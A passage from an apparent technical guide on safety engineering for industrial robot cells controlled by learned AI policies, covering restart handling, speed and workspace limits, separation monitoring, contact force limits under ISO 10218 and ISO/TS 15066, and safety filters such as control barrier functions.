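A restart interlock prevents the arm from moving until someone resets it, but it does not check whether the next command suits the scene. With a taught program, the technician can return the arm to a known point and restart from there. A learned policy may resume with commands and information from before the stop.

Many policies produce several motion targets at once and queue them. If the example policy keeps running through a 30-second stop, it produces about 300 targets for an arm that is not moving. After the reset, the motion controller might execute the old targets in order, or move directly to the latest one at the highest speed allowed.

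Some policies also use a memory of recent images or actions. If the arm stops while holding a part and a worker removes the part, the memory may still contain images of a full gripper. The policy may then continue moving the arm to the fixture with nothing to load. Even a policy without memory can perform poorly, because the demonstrations may not have included starting halfway through a task after a worker has rearranged the bin.

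The first steps in a safer restart are to delete the queued commands and clear the policy's memory. The control program then checks whether the gripper is empty, and a taught movement brings the arm slowly to a known starting position. This movement needs a clear path, so a person may first have to free an arm that has stopped deep in the bin. The policy receives new images and takes over only after the arm has reached the starting position.

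The first of these steps fits the Resetting state in PackML, a standard set of machine states for production lines. OPC Foundation's *PackMLExecuteStateMachineType* says that in this state the machine tries to clear errors and the causes of a stop before it becomes idle. No hazardous motion should happen during Resetting, so the control program can delete the queue and clear the memory then, but it has to return the arm to its starting position later.

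Automatic resumption needs the same preparation. If the example arm enters monitored standstill whenever the operator reaches into the fixture, it may stop and resume hundreds of times a shift, often after the operator has moved something. The control program should discard old commands each time before the safety controller allows movement again. Otherwise, the speed and workspace limits still apply, but the arm may press a new part onto one already in the fixture, and someone will have to go in and clear the jam.

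## Setting speed and workspace limits

The integrator has to choose the speed and workspace limits before drawing the cell's floor plan, because the stopping distance depends on how fast the arm is allowed to move and the position of the fence depends on how far it is allowed to reach. A taught program can keep the arm clear of both limits on every cycle, but with a learned policy the integrator should expect the arm to reach each limit eventually.

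### Reduced speed and monitored speed

Every application must have a reduced-speed function. According to Umbreit's article for IBF Solutions, this function limits the robot's speed to a value the integrator chooses, which may not exceed 250 mm/s. It mainly protects people who work close to a powered arm, such as someone teaching points or recording demonstrations. At 250 mm/s, the arm moves about 25 cm in the second or so that a person needs to react.

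Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition distinguishes reduced speed from monitored speed, which can be higher. In the example cell, the monitored speed during production is 1.0 m/s. The edition also allows an optional high-speed manual mode for verifying a program, in which a person must hold an enabling device. This mode is of little use with a learned policy because the policy's path varies from run to run.

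Different points on a robot arm can move at different speeds, so the safety controller calculates the speed of a few of them from the joint angles. The most important is the tool centre point (TCP), which usually lies between the gripper's fingers. Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table* lists the TCP and the elbow, on the reasoning that no section between them can move faster than its faster end. That reasoning does not cover anything that sticks out beyond the TCP.

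When the wrist turns at an angular speed *ω*, a point at distance *r* from the joint moves at:

v = ω·r

Suppose the TCP is 0.2 m from the wrist joint and moves at the limit of 1.0 m/s, so that *ω* is 5 radians per second. If the policy grips a steel bar at one end and the other end extends 0.3 m beyond the TCP, that far end moves at 2.5 m/s, two and a half times the limit. A 3 kg steel bar can easily be that long. According to ABB's manual *Functional safety and SafeMove* (2025), the robot maker's safety software lets the integrator add up to eight monitored points around the tool. If the points form a box around the gripper and the part, nothing inside the box can move faster than the limit.

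When a point exceeds its limit, ABB's safety controller performs a category 0 or category 1 stop, or only changes an output signal, depending on the settings. The signal protects people only if other equipment responds to it. The tool speed limits do not apply in manual mode, where a separate function limits the arm to 250 mm/s or a lower value. An integrator who sets a limit of 100 mm/s around the fixture therefore has to lower the manual limit too, so that the slower speed protects someone recording demonstrations there in manual mode.

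### The spaces around the arm

The standard uses several terms for the space in and around a cell:

- The **maximum space** is everything that the arm, tool and workpiece can reach.
- The **restricted space**, as in the risk assessment, is the part of the maximum space that the limits leave to the arm.
- The **operating space** is the part of the restricted space that the arm actually uses while it carries out its task program.
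- The **safeguarded space** is the area that guards and protective devices enclose or watch. It has to contain the whole restricted space.

Hartmann and colleagues say the new name for the safeguarded space is "protected space", but the contents list in BSI's edition of Part 2 still uses the old name.

An integrator can measure a taught program's operating space by running the program. Under the risk assessment's worst-case assumption, a learned policy's operating space is the entire restricted space, including the areas behind the arm and around its elbow.

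### Ways to limit motion

ISO's contents list for Part 1 names four ways of limiting motion: mechanical, electro-mechanical, software-based and dynamic.

Mechanical limiting uses a hard stop, such as a steel block on the base joint. The stop needs no power or software, but it must withstand an impact at full speed and load. It limits a joint's angle rather than the gripper's position. Hard stops suit limits that never change, such as one that keeps the arm from swinging towards a walkway. They can also protect someone working under the arm. ABB warns that working beneath an unbalanced axis may require PL e, which ABB's software functions do not reach, and suggests additional mechanical stops.

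In electro-mechanical limiting, the joint trips a switch at a set angle, which triggers a stop. A switch is easier to move than a steel block, but the arm keeps moving past the set angle until the brakes stop it. This method suits robots that have no safety-rated software.

With software-based limiting, the safety controller enforces stored limits, which can be ranges of joint angles or zones in space. Joint ranges can replace mechanical stops, but they do not follow the shape of a cell. ABB points out that a joint can leave its range while the gripper is still in a place that looks safe. Zones suit cells where the boundary runs along a fence or a machine, as in the example cell.

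Dynamic limiting changes the limits during operation. In the example cell, a scanner could detect the operator at the fixture, and the safety controller would then close off the zone around the fixture while the arm keeps working over the bin. This avoids many stops, but the change takes time. If a boundary becomes active when a Universal Robots arm is already too close to stop, the arm will pass it. The arm's slower set of limits can take up to 500 ms to take effect after an external signal, and at 1.0 m/s the arm can travel half a metre in that time. The scanner therefore has to detect the operator well before they can reach the fixture.

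### From the limit to the fence

ABB's robots start to brake only after they have crossed a limit, so the limit has to lie inside the fence by at least the stopping distance. Suppose everything the example arm needs to reach fits into a rectangular zone of 2.0 m by 1.5 m. With a margin *s* on every side, the fence encloses an area of:

A = (2.0 + 2s)(1.5 + 2s)

The table uses the stopping distances calculated earlier for the example arm. The zone itself takes up 3.0 m².

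| Speed limit | Margin on each side | Area inside the fence | Area lost to the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.05 m | 3.4 m² | 0.4 m² |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.13 m | 4.0 m² | 1.0 m² |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.35 m | 5.9 m² | 2.9 m² |
| 2.0 m/s | 1.10 m | 15.5 m² | 12.5 m² |

At 1.0 m/s the margin almost doubles the floor area, and at 2.0 m/s the cell needs five times the area of the zone. The margin only keeps the arm from hitting the fence. If people can be inside the cell while the arm has power, they need additional room, or the arm could pin them against the fence.

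A slow zone along the boundary makes most of the margin usable. Suppose the outer 0.30 m has a speed limit of 0.25 m/s. An arm that enters this strip at 1.0 m/s triggers a stop at the inner edge and comes to rest 0.35 m further on, 0.05 m beyond the outer edge. An arm that obeys the slow limit and then crosses the outer edge also stops within 0.05 m. The arm can therefore work slowly in 0.30 m of the 0.35 m margin without the fence being moved. The strip must not be too thin, because a fast arm can cut through the corner of a very thin zone without triggering a reaction, according to ABB.

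All these margins are based on an arm that holds a steady speed until the brakes act. ABB notes that an arm accelerating hard towards a limit goes faster and needs more distance to stop, and a policy can command such a movement at any time. If the example arm is accelerating at 2.5 m/s² when it crosses the limit at 1.0 m/s, and the reaction takes 0.15 seconds, it reaches almost 1.4 m/s and stops 0.56 m past the limit instead of 0.35 m.

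Monitoring inside the robot can react much faster than a chain that starts at a light curtain. ABB gives a reaction time of 24 ms for a cycle time of 8 ms, and with that delay the accelerating arm would stop within 0.25 m. A margin of 0.35 m is therefore enough with a reaction time of 24 ms, but not with 150 ms. The integrator needs the manufacturer's reaction time for the specific function and should test the stop with the arm accelerating.

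### How two makers implement the limits

Most large robot makers sell safety functions of this kind. FANUC's are called Dual Check Safety, and KUKA's are called SafeOperation. The table compares ABB's and Universal Robots' functions.

| | ABB | Universal Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | PL d | PL d, with fewer than 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour for each function |
| Workspace limits | Up to 16 zones and 8 sets of joint ranges | Joint ranges and flat boundaries called safety planes |
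| Speed limits | Joints, TCP, elbow and up to 8 points on the tool | Joints, TCP and elbow |
| Reaction at a limit | Stops the arm after it crosses, or sends a signal | Slows or stops the arm before it crosses |
| Published timing | 24 ms reaction at an 8 ms cycle | Reduced settings within 500 ms of an external signal |

Universal Robots' arms brake before they reach an active safety plane, so the integrator does not have to add 0.35 m beyond the plane for braking, but should allow for the stated tolerance of 40 mm. The speed limit has a tolerance of 50 mm/s, so a careful calculation for a limit of 1.0 m/s uses 1.05 m/s.

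ABB's safety controller makes two kinds of check. The first compares the motor positions that the motion controller orders with those that the drives report, and stops the arm if they differ too much. This detects a faulty drive but not a bad command, because the ordered and reported positions still match when an arm follows a policy's commands into the fence. The second compares the arm's position and speed with the integrator's limits, and two processors perform it in parallel.

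The Swedish research institute RISE has assessed ABB's system, and the testing company TÜV Rheinland has assessed Universal Robots' system, according to the makers. ABB's June 2025 manual and Universal Robots' entry on joint limits still cite the 2011 edition of Part 1, so an integrator who works to the 2025 edition should ask the maker which functions meet it. Zones are an optional extra on ABB's robots, so an arm with a safety controller may still be unable to enforce a boundary in space.

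### Why clipping the policy's outputs is not enough

Developers often clip a policy's outputs. A few lines of code replace any target outside a permitted box with the nearest point inside it, and shorten any step that is too long. In the example cell, with ten targets a second, a maximum step of 10 cm corresponds to a speed of 1.0 m/s.

The code checks commands, whereas the safety controller monitors the arm's measured movement. If a network delay makes two targets arrive together, the motion controller may try to cover 20 cm in a tenth of a second. The arm could then reach 2.0 m/s and need 1.10 m to stop, even though each step passed the check. A permitted gripper position can also put the elbow outside the box. If a drive fault moves the arm, the code has no command to clip. The code usually runs on the same computer as the policy, so one crash or faulty update can affect both. Nobody has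 assessed how often the code fails.

Limits in the ordinary motion controller have similar weaknesses. ABB's SafeMove Assistant reads the safety limits and plans the arm's path to stay within them, by default at 96 per cent of the permitted speed. ABB states that it is "not a safety function". It also does not account for corrections sent through Externally Guided Motion, an interface that lets an outside computer steer the arm, so an integrator who connects a policy this way should expect more safety stops.

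These stops are a good reason to clip the outputs anyway. After an ABB arm crosses a position limit in automatic mode, someone has to switch to manual mode and drive it back. If one pick in 100,000 crosses a limit, the example cell has 36 of these stops a year. Clipping the targets slightly inside the safety limits can prevent most of them, but anyone doing the safety calculation has to assume the clipping fails.

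Engineers have to turn the clipping off when they test the safety limits. Otherwise the arm may never reach a limit, which would leave the safety function untested. ABB provides a setting that disables SafeMove Assistant for this purpose.

### Errors that make a correct limit useless

The safety controller calculates the position of the gripper and the part from the joint angles and from dimensions that someone has entered, because it cannot detect either one directly. If a technician fits a gripper that is 12 cm longer without updating the dimensions, the gripper will be 12 cm past a boundary before the safety controller reacts. When a robot changes tools by itself, a safety-rated signal has to select the matching dimensions.

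A held part causes the same error if it extends past the modelled tool. ABB's software represents the tool with up to four simple shapes and can generate them automatically, but the integrator has to make sure they also cover the part. A taught program usually grips a part in the same place every time, but a learned policy may grip a 30 cm bar at either end or in the middle. The shapes then have to extend 30 cm in every direction the bar could point, which keeps the arm further from the boundary even when the gripper is empty.

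An incorrect payload can affect ABB's check on the drives as well as the braking distance, because the check allows for a small lag between the ordered and measured positions, and that lag depends on the load. One ABB arm, the CRB 15000, can verify its payload by measuring joint torque during a straight upward movement. The integrator has to enter every possible payload in advance, because the result for any other is undefined. The example policy may pick up two parts at once, so the list would have to include 6 kg as well as 3 kg. A taught program would have to perform the lift, because the check needs a straight line at a set speed.

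Limits can also move with the robot. According to Universal Robots' *Configurable Safety Functions*, positions and speeds are relative to the robot's base. If someone remounts the arm rotated by 5 degrees, a boundary point 1.5 m from the base shifts by 13 cm, even though its stored coordinates have not changed.

If the arm presses parts into place in the fixture, its measured position lags behind the commanded one, and ABB lets the integrator relax the drive check there to avoid false alarms. Nobody may enter the arm's working space while the relaxed check is active, even if monitored standstill is on. In the example cell, the control system therefore has to end the relaxed check before the operator reaches into the fixture.

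A gripper can open and drop a part while the robot stays within its speed and workspace limits. Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces* states that the company's safety system does not monitor whether the tool or its cable works, so the risk assessment's assumption about falling parts still applies.

### Checksums and access rights

Hartmann and colleagues report that both parts of the new edition have sections on setting the parameters of safety functions. These sections cover checksums, verification of the settings and, in Part 2, protection against unauthorized changes.

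A checksum is a short code that the software calculates from all the settings. If someone changes even one coordinate of a zone, the checksum will almost certainly change. The integrator records the checksum after checking the limits on the real robot, and anyone can later compare it with the current checksum. On ABB's robots, the control program can also read the checksum, so it could block the policy from starting after an unexpected change.

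ABB allows only users with a specific permission to load safety settings, and expects the integrator to lock the settings after validation. The people who retrain the policy and the computer that runs it do not need this permission. With it, someone under pressure to shorten the cycle might raise the speed limit from 1.0 to 1.2 m/s, which would increase the stopping distance from 0.35 m to 0.47 m, and the arm could hit the fence.

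A matching checksum shows that the settings have not changed, but not that they are still right. The checksum still matches after the technician fits the longer gripper. ABB therefore tells users to review the settings whenever they replace a tool or robot part or rebuild the cell, and to validate them again after every update of the safety controller's software. Retraining the policy does not change the checksum either, even if the new version has learned to pick up bars by one end.

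## Setting separation distances and contact limits where people share the space

The example arm and the operator both have to reach the fixture, so no fence or fixed boundary can keep them apart all the time. The integrator can either make the arm stop before the operator reaches it or keep the arm slow and weak enough that contact doesn't injure anyone. A learned policy hardly changes the separation distance calculation, but it undermines much of the testing behind contact limits.

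### Collaborative applications and hand guiding

Part 2 calls such a cell a collaborative application, since it no longer calls robots "collaborative". According to the introduction in BSI's edition, the safety functions that make collaboration possible can belong to the robot, a separate protective device or both. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) warn in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that people who think arms sold as "collaborative robots" are inherently safe may leave out protection the application needs.

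Umbreit's article for IBF Solutions lists three methods of collaboration. A person can guide the arm by hand, the arm can slow down or stop as people come closer (speed and separation monitoring, or SSM), or safety functions can keep the arm too slow and weak to injure anyone it touches (power and force limiting, or PFL).

In hand-guided control, a person moves the arm by pushing or pulling it, usually with a handle, so the policy does not control where the arm goes. Engineers often record demonstrations this way. BSI's edition links the hand-guiding clause to the Machinery Directive's requirements on ergonomics and vibration, which matter because the person keeps a hand on the machine.

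The risk rises when the person lets go of the arm at the end of a demonstration. If the policy takes over immediately, the arm can move off at 1.0 m/s with the engineer's face half a metre away. Part 2 has a clause on transitions in collaborative applications. A cautious design keeps the arm in monitored standstill until the person has moved out of its reach and pressed a start button there. Some training methods let a person grab the arm mid-task to correct the policy, and each correction ends with the same kind of handover from person to policy.

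### Speed and separation monitoring

With speed and separation monitoring (SSM), sensors measure the distance between the person and the arm, and the safety controller slows or stops the arm if that distance becomes too short. Hartmann and colleagues report that ISO moved the formulas for the required distance from ISO/TS 15066 into the normative Annex L of ISO 10218-2.

With the symbols from the stopping calculation, where *v* is the arm's speed, *t*ᵣ the reaction time and *a* the deceleration, the required distance *S* is:

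S = vₕ·(tᵣ + v/a) + v·tᵣ + v²/(2a) + C + Zₚ + Zᵣ

The table explains each term and gives its value for the example arm at 1.0 m/s, with a person approaching at a walking speed *v*ₕ of 1.6 m/s.

| Term | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| vₕ·(tᵣ + v/a) | The person's travel until the arm is still | 1.6 × 0.55 = 0.88 m |
| v·tᵣ | The arm's travel before it brakes | 0.15 m |
| v²/(2a) | The arm's travel while it brakes | 0.20 m |
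| C | How far a body part can intrude before the sensor detects it | 0.25 m |
| Zₚ + Zᵣ | Errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot | Included in C |
| **S** | **Required distance** | **1.48 m** |

The person's travel makes up more than half of the total, so a shorter stopping time saves more space than the reduction in the arm's own travel. The total is also sensitive to the assumed walking speed. Someone running at 3 m/s covers 1.65 m in 0.55 seconds and would reach the arm before it stopped.

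*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) uses the same walking speed and the same 0.25 m, with a camera that tracks 18 points on the body. Its 0.25 m also includes prediction errors. If a sensor's data sheet gives a position error of 0.10 m and the integrator lists it separately, the required distance is 1.58 m. A scanner near the floor needs a much larger allowance, because a standing person can stretch a hand roughly 0.85 m ahead of their legs. With 0.85 m for *C*, the required distance becomes 2.08 m.

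The formula also works in reverse. Given the measured distance *d*, Parma and colleagues calculate the highest speed at which the arm can still stop in time:

v = √(vₕ² + (a·tᵣ)² + 2a·(d − C)) − a·tᵣ − vₕ

| Distance to the person | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| 1.48 m | 1.00 m/s |
| 1.25 m | 0.80 m/s |
| 1.00 m | 0.56 m/s |
| 0.75 m | 0.30 m/s |
| 0.49 m | 0 |

The arm must be stationary by the time the person is 0.49 m away, because the person covers 0.24 m during the reaction time and the allowance adds 0.25 m. An operator working at the fixture is closer than that to where the arm delivers parts, so with SSM alone the arm can load the fixture only after the operator has stepped back. This can slow production a lot. In a simulation by Parma and colleagues, an arm that followed the plain formula averaged 15 per cent of its planned speed.

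### Separation with a learned policy

The formula does not include the arm's path, so the required distance holds for a learned policy as well as a taught program. But the integrator has to enter the worst motion the safety functions allow.

Parma and colleagues count only the part of the arm's speed that points towards the person, so an arm moving away does not have to brake. But a policy can turn the arm around with its next target, a tenth of a second later, so it is safer to assume the arm is always moving towards the person at its full speed.

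The policy may also accelerate the arm during the reaction time. Suppose the person is 1.0 m away, the arm is moving at the permitted 0.56 m/s, and the policy accelerates it at 2.5 m/s² for 0.15 seconds before the brakes act. The arm reaches 0.94 m/s, and the required distance grows to 1.38 m. Even without the 0.25 m allowance, the required distance would be 1.13 m, so the arm and the person could collide before the arm stops. The integrator can set lower speeds for each distance or use speed monitoring that reacts within a few hundredths of a second.

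The safety controller has to use the distance between a person and the nearest point of the arm or its load. If it measured to the gripper instead, a bar that sticks out 30 cm past the gripper would use up the whole allowance.

SSM also depends on safety-rated sensing of people. The policy's cameras do not qualify, even if the policy has learned to slow down near people. According to Parma and colleagues, certified systems that track people in real time have started to come to market since IEC published a specification for vision-based protective devices in 2022. Part 2 also requires the handbook to state how many people the SSM system allows for. A second person who steps out from behind the first can be closer to the arm than the sensors have reported.

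### Clamping and impact

PFL allows the arm to touch people while it moves, as long as the force and pressure stay below set limits. Part 2 distinguishes two kinds of contact. In quasi-static contact, or clamping, a body part is trapped, such as a hand between the gripper and the fixture. In transient contact, or impact, the arm pushes the body part aside.

Annex M gives force and pressure limits for 29 body regions. The annex is informative, but Hartmann and colleagues consider it essential because the main text refers to it. Zanella and colleagues report that ISO took the limits unchanged from ISO/TS 15066. For most regions the impact limit is twice the clamping limit, on the reasoning that tissue tolerates a short load better than a long one. This increase does not apply to the skull, forehead and face.

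Umbreit explains that the pressure limits matter most for sharp edges on tools and workpieces, and the force limits for broad contact, such as a padded arm against a shoulder. A contact has to meet both limits, because a sharp corner can break the skin at a force that would be harmless from a flat surface.

### From a force limit to a speed

ISO/TS 15066 converts a force limit into a speed limit for the arm using a simple model, which Zanella and colleagues derive step by step. In the model, the arm is a mass *m*ᵣ moving at speed *v*, the body part is a mass *m*ₕ at rest, and the tissue between them is a spring of stiffness *k*.

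During the impact the spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed. Momentum is conserved, so the kinetic energy that has gone into the spring by then is ½μv², where:

μ = mᵣ·mₕ/(mᵣ + mₕ)

A spring pressed with force *F* stores an energy of F²/(2k). Setting the two energies equal gives the highest speed at which the force stays within the limit:

v = F/√(μ·k)

A trapped body part cannot move away, so it behaves like an infinitely heavy mass and μ equals *m*ᵣ. The lower clamping limit then applies as well.

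When the example arm holds two parts, it acts like a mass of 20 kg at the gripper. The impact limit is 280 N for both the hand and the chest. For the hand, *m*ₕ is 0.6 kg, which makes μ 0.583 kg, and the stiffness is 75,000 N/m, so the permitted speed is 1.33 m/s. For the chest, μ is 13.3 kg and the stiffness is 25,000 N/m, so the permitted speed is only 0.48 m/s. The hand allows a higher speed because it is light and the arm knocks it aside easily.

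*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists the forces, stiffnesses and masses from the specification. The table shows some of these values and the speeds, rounded down, that they give for the example arm.

| Body region | Clamping limit | Stiffness | Mass | Speed if free to move | Speed if trapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
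| Face | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.12 m/s | 0.05 m/s |
| Chest | 140 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.48 m/s | 0.19 m/s |
| Upper arm and elbow | 150 N | 30 N/mm | 3 kg | 1.07 m/s | 0.19 m/s |
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 1.33 m/s | 0.11 m/s |
| Lower leg | 130 N | 60 N/mm | 75 kg | 0.26 m/s | 0.11 m/s |

Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) reported a similar result for the hand in *ISO/TS 15066*. They applied the model to Universal Robots' UR10e, with an effective mass of 10.87 kg, and got 1.25 m/s for a hand that can move away. This is slightly cautious, since the formula gives about 1.36 m/s for the UR10e. For the chest, the formula gives about 0.61 m/s for the UR10e and 0.48 m/s for the heavier example arm.

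The example arm's production speed of 1.0 m/s is therefore acceptable for a free hand but far too high for a face, a chest or a trapped hand. Even at the reduced speed of 250 mm/s, the arm exceeds the limit for a trapped hand by more than a factor of two.

The speed limit covers only the initial impact. If the arm keeps pushing, a safety-rated force limit has to hold the remaining force below the clamping limit, which is 140 N for a hand. The force limit cannot replace the speed limit because, as Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, robots that stop when they detect contact react too slowly to reduce the initial peak force much.

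### Measuring force and pressure

The 2025 edition requires the integrator to measure contact forces and pressures, and Annex N describes a method. The measuring device has a spring that matches the stiffness of the chosen body region and a soft layer that imitates tissue. An engineer fixes the device at a possible contact point and lets the arm hit it. Software compares the peak force in the first half-second with the impact limit, and the force after that with the clamping limit. A pressure-sensitive sheet can show where the force concentrates.

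Kirschner and colleagues tested four commercial arms this way and found that the model predicts forces on a trapped hand poorly. They treated the hand as immovable and set each arm's speed to a value meant to produce 280 N. A Techman TM5 produced 427 N at one point and 292 N at another 20 cm further from its base. The UR10e produced 316 N and 230 N. For the back, the model mostly predicted more force than the device recorded. An integrator can use the formula to choose a starting speed, but needs to measure the force to confirm it.

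Kirschner and colleagues needed about 0.87 hours to find a permissible speed for one contact point and one body part, without measuring pressure. Testing three contact points against two body parts would take 5.2 hours. They say the integrator has to repeat the measurements whenever the cell changes, which makes frequent changes uneconomical.

### Disputes over the limits

Researchers disagree about whether the limits are too strict or too lenient. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) calls the calculated speed "severely conservative", partly because it considers the specification's estimate of the arm's effective mass, half the moving mass plus the load, often too high. It also objects to the assumption of a fully inelastic collision, in which the two masses do not bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues convincingly answer the second objection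 by pointing out that the force peaks when the tissue is most compressed, before any bounce, so bouncing does not affect the limit.

They do find a gap in how ISO/TS 15066 handles clamping. It lowers the permitted force when a body part is trapped, but the formula uses the same mass for that body part as if it could still move away. For the example arm and a trapped hand, this would give a speed limit of 0.66 m/s, instead of 0.11 m/s if the hand were treated as unable to move.

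Kirschner and colleagues found a related problem: ISO/TS 15066 defined contact types inconsistently. One passage classified a contact by whether the person could move away, while another also considered how long it lasted. A trapped hand that the arm releases within half a second could count as either type. Depending on the reading, the UR10e could hit the same hand at 1.25 m/s or at 0.28 m/s. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition classifies contact by whether the person can move away. An integrator should therefore treat a hand against the fixture as trapped, however quickly the arm pulls back.

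The origin of the limits is also a weak point. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* explains that the first values came from searches of literature and injury databases. A project with the University of Mainz then used a small plunger to measure the forces and pressures at which people begin to feel pain. Zanella and colleagues report that the volunteers were 100 healthy adults, and consider pain a cautious criterion because it normally begins before injury. But the survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) notes that most of the limits remain preliminary because they rest on unverified data from the literature.

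The evidence against the limits is strongest for sharp objects. Thumm and colleagues cite laboratory tests in which contacts within the ISO limits damaged skin when an edged object pressed on a trapped body part. In a later study, critical skin injuries required impact speeds 5 to 20 times higher when the body part could move away than when it was trapped. The survey of robotic hands reports a threshold of about 168 N for a wedge hitting the shoulder muscle and 272 N for a cylinder.

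For a cell that handles steel parts, this matters more than the complaint that the limits are too strict. According to Kirschner and colleagues, ISO/TS 15066 itself says to avoid sharp contact altogether. ISO has also drafted a technical report on contact with machinery in general, including sliding contact. The draft went back to the committee and was still unpublished in February 2026.

### Contact tests with a learned policy

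A contact test covers one point on the arm, gripper or part hitting one body region, in one posture and at one speed. With a taught program, an integrator can find the places on the path where the arm could trap someone and test the worst of them, but a learned policy has no fixed path. Thumm and colleagues note that many earlier methods with formal safety guarantees assume either that the path is known and rules out clamping, or that contact happens only at the tool. Neither assumption holds for an autonomous robot, because any part of the arm may touch a person.

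In the example cell, the policy chooses how to grip each part, so it may carry a part with a corner in front even if the integrator measured the force with the flat side facing the operator. Zanella and colleagues point out that the force limits assume a contact area of about 1 cm², and that the permitted speed falls in proportion to the area when pressure is the limit. A corner with a contact area of 0.1 cm² would reduce the permitted speed for a trapped hand from 0.11 m/s to about 0.01 m/s.

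The policy also determines where the arm goes. The arm may approach the fixture from the left in every test and from the right a month later, and its elbow may then trap the operator's forearm against a post that nobody considered. Posture also affects how hard the arm presses, as the 20 cm shift in the TM5 test shows. An almost straight arm can press especially hard, and Kirschner and colleagues report that ISO/TS 15066 advises against contact in such postures. A policy may still stretch the arm that far unless a safety function limits the joint angles.

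Training can make hard contact less common. *ContactRL* (2025) describes a policy that hands small objects to a person and was penalized during training for pressing too hard on the person's hand. In tests, the robot's own sensor measured forces that stayed below 10 N. That is a good result for the handovers tested, but it does not establish a maximum force for untested grips or approaches.

As in the risk assessment, the integrator has to start from what the safety functions allow. For each place where people can be, this means assuming the heaviest load, the sharpest edge the gripper could present, the least favourable posture and the most sensitive body region within reach. Zanella and colleagues calculated how much such worst-case assumptions slow a light research arm without a gripper or load. If the controller cannot determine which body part the arm might hit or whether the person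 could be trapped, the arm has to keep to the limit for a trapped face, about 0.10 m/s.

Changes to the cell can rule out some of the worst cases. Leaving a gap wide enough for an arm between the robot and a post removes a clamping point. A closed gripper housing can cover the edges of small parts however the policy picks them up. Padding on the robot's elbow spreads the force of contact, but padding on the gripper doesn't cushion contact with the corner of a part that sticks out beyond it. If a multi-fingered hand replaces the gripper, its fingers can pinch, and the survey of robotic hands found no standard that addresses this hazard.

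For the example cell, PFL at the fixture would be practical only with blunt parts. The last 10 cm of the approach would take 0.9 seconds of the six-second cycle at 0.11 m/s, but about ten seconds at 0.01 m/s. With sharp steel parts and a policy that may present any edge, SSM is the better choice, and the arm has to wait until the operator steps back. If that slows production too much, the turntable from the risk assessment lets the arm and the operator work at the same time.

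## Placing the learned policy behind the safety functions

With SSM at the fixture, the example arm stops before it can reach the operator, whatever the policy commands. But the policy still affects how often the arm stops, and many developers put a safety filter after the policy to make these stops rarer. Some filter designs can also make the policy fail more often.

### The command path

The policy sends its targets to the motion controller, and a filter between the two, if there is one, can change or block them. The safety controller is outside this chain and can override every part of it.

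| Component | Role in the example cell | What a fault can do |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | Sends ten targets a second | Send the arm anywhere |
| Safety filter (optional) | Changes or blocks targets | Let a bad target through or block a good one |
| Motion controller | Moves the joints to the target | Move the arm differently from the target |
| Safety controller | Stops the arm at a limit | Leave people unprotected, so it has to meet a performance level |

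Ando argues in *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics* that the policy's output should be "a proposal, not a command". Other software can reject the proposal, and controllers on the robot keep the final authority to stop. Ando also wants each proposal to expire after a set time, for example 500 ms. That is too long for the example cell, because an operator walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.8 m in that time. A new target arrives every 100 ms, so an expiry time of 200 ms would still tolerate one missing target.

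### Conditions for an untrusted policy

The risk assessment's worst-case assumption holds only if the policy has no way to affect safety except through its motion commands. The integrator therefore has to check the policy's access to the safety settings, the hardware it shares with the safety controller, and the sensors that detect people.

The computer that runs the policy must not be able to change safety parameters. It is easy to deny it permission to load them, but ordinary signals can have the same effect. If the policy's computer rather than a scanner sent the signal that closes off the zone around the fixture, a wrong output could open the zone while the operator's hands were in the fixture. The policy also must not control signals that reset a protective stop or select a tool's dimensions.

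A failure in shared hardware must not disable both the policy and the protection against it. Jenny Shern, general manager of the controller maker NexCOBOT, says in Automation World's *More Skilled, More Ubiquitous & More Safe* that functional safety operates independently of the AI and motion control. But functional safety does not need separate hardware. Robotics & Automation News (2025) describes a NexCOBOT system that handles motion, safety and AI on a single platform, and Neuron Automation's *The end of separate worlds* (2026) promotes safety software that shares its hardware with the ordinary control.

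Sharing hardware can be acceptable if the maker has shown that a crash, an overload or overheating on the policy's side cannot delay the safety functions. Without that evidence, a separate safety controller is better. A shared power supply is a simpler case, because the example arm's brakes close when the power fails.

The sensors that detect people must work independently of the policy. A safety-rated camera may also send its images to the policy, but the policy's software must not process them before the safety function receives them. The policy can also move the arm so that a large part it is holding hides the operator from a sensor. The safety function therefore has to treat a blocked view as if someone were there.

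### Why developers add a filter

A cell can meet all these conditions and still stop too often to be useful in production. If one pick in 100 triggers a protective stop that takes a minute to clear, the example cell has six stops an hour and loses a tenth of its working time.

Clipping the policy's targets to a fixed box prevents some of these stops but does not account for a moving person. A filter can use the current positions of the arm and nearby people to slow or redirect the arm before the safety controller has to react.

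### Control barrier functions

Many filters use a control barrier function (CBF), a formula that measures how far the robot is from an unsafe state. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives a standard version.

The engineer first chooses a function *h* of the robot's state *x* that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. The safe set is then:

C = {x : h(x) ≥ 0}

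For a flat machine wall beside the example fixture, *h* could be the distance from the gripper to the wall in metres.

The next step is a condition on how fast *h* may fall, where *γ* is a positive number that the engineer chooses:

dh/dt ≥ −γ·h

The arm may approach the wall no faster than *γ* times the remaining distance. With *γ* at 2 per second, it may approach at up to 1.0 m/s from 0.5 m away, at up to 0.2 m/s from 0.1 m away, and not at all once it reaches the wall. If the arm starts in the safe set and always meets this condition, it stays in the safe set.

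Finally, the filter looks for the permitted command *u* that is closest to the policy's command:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −γ·h

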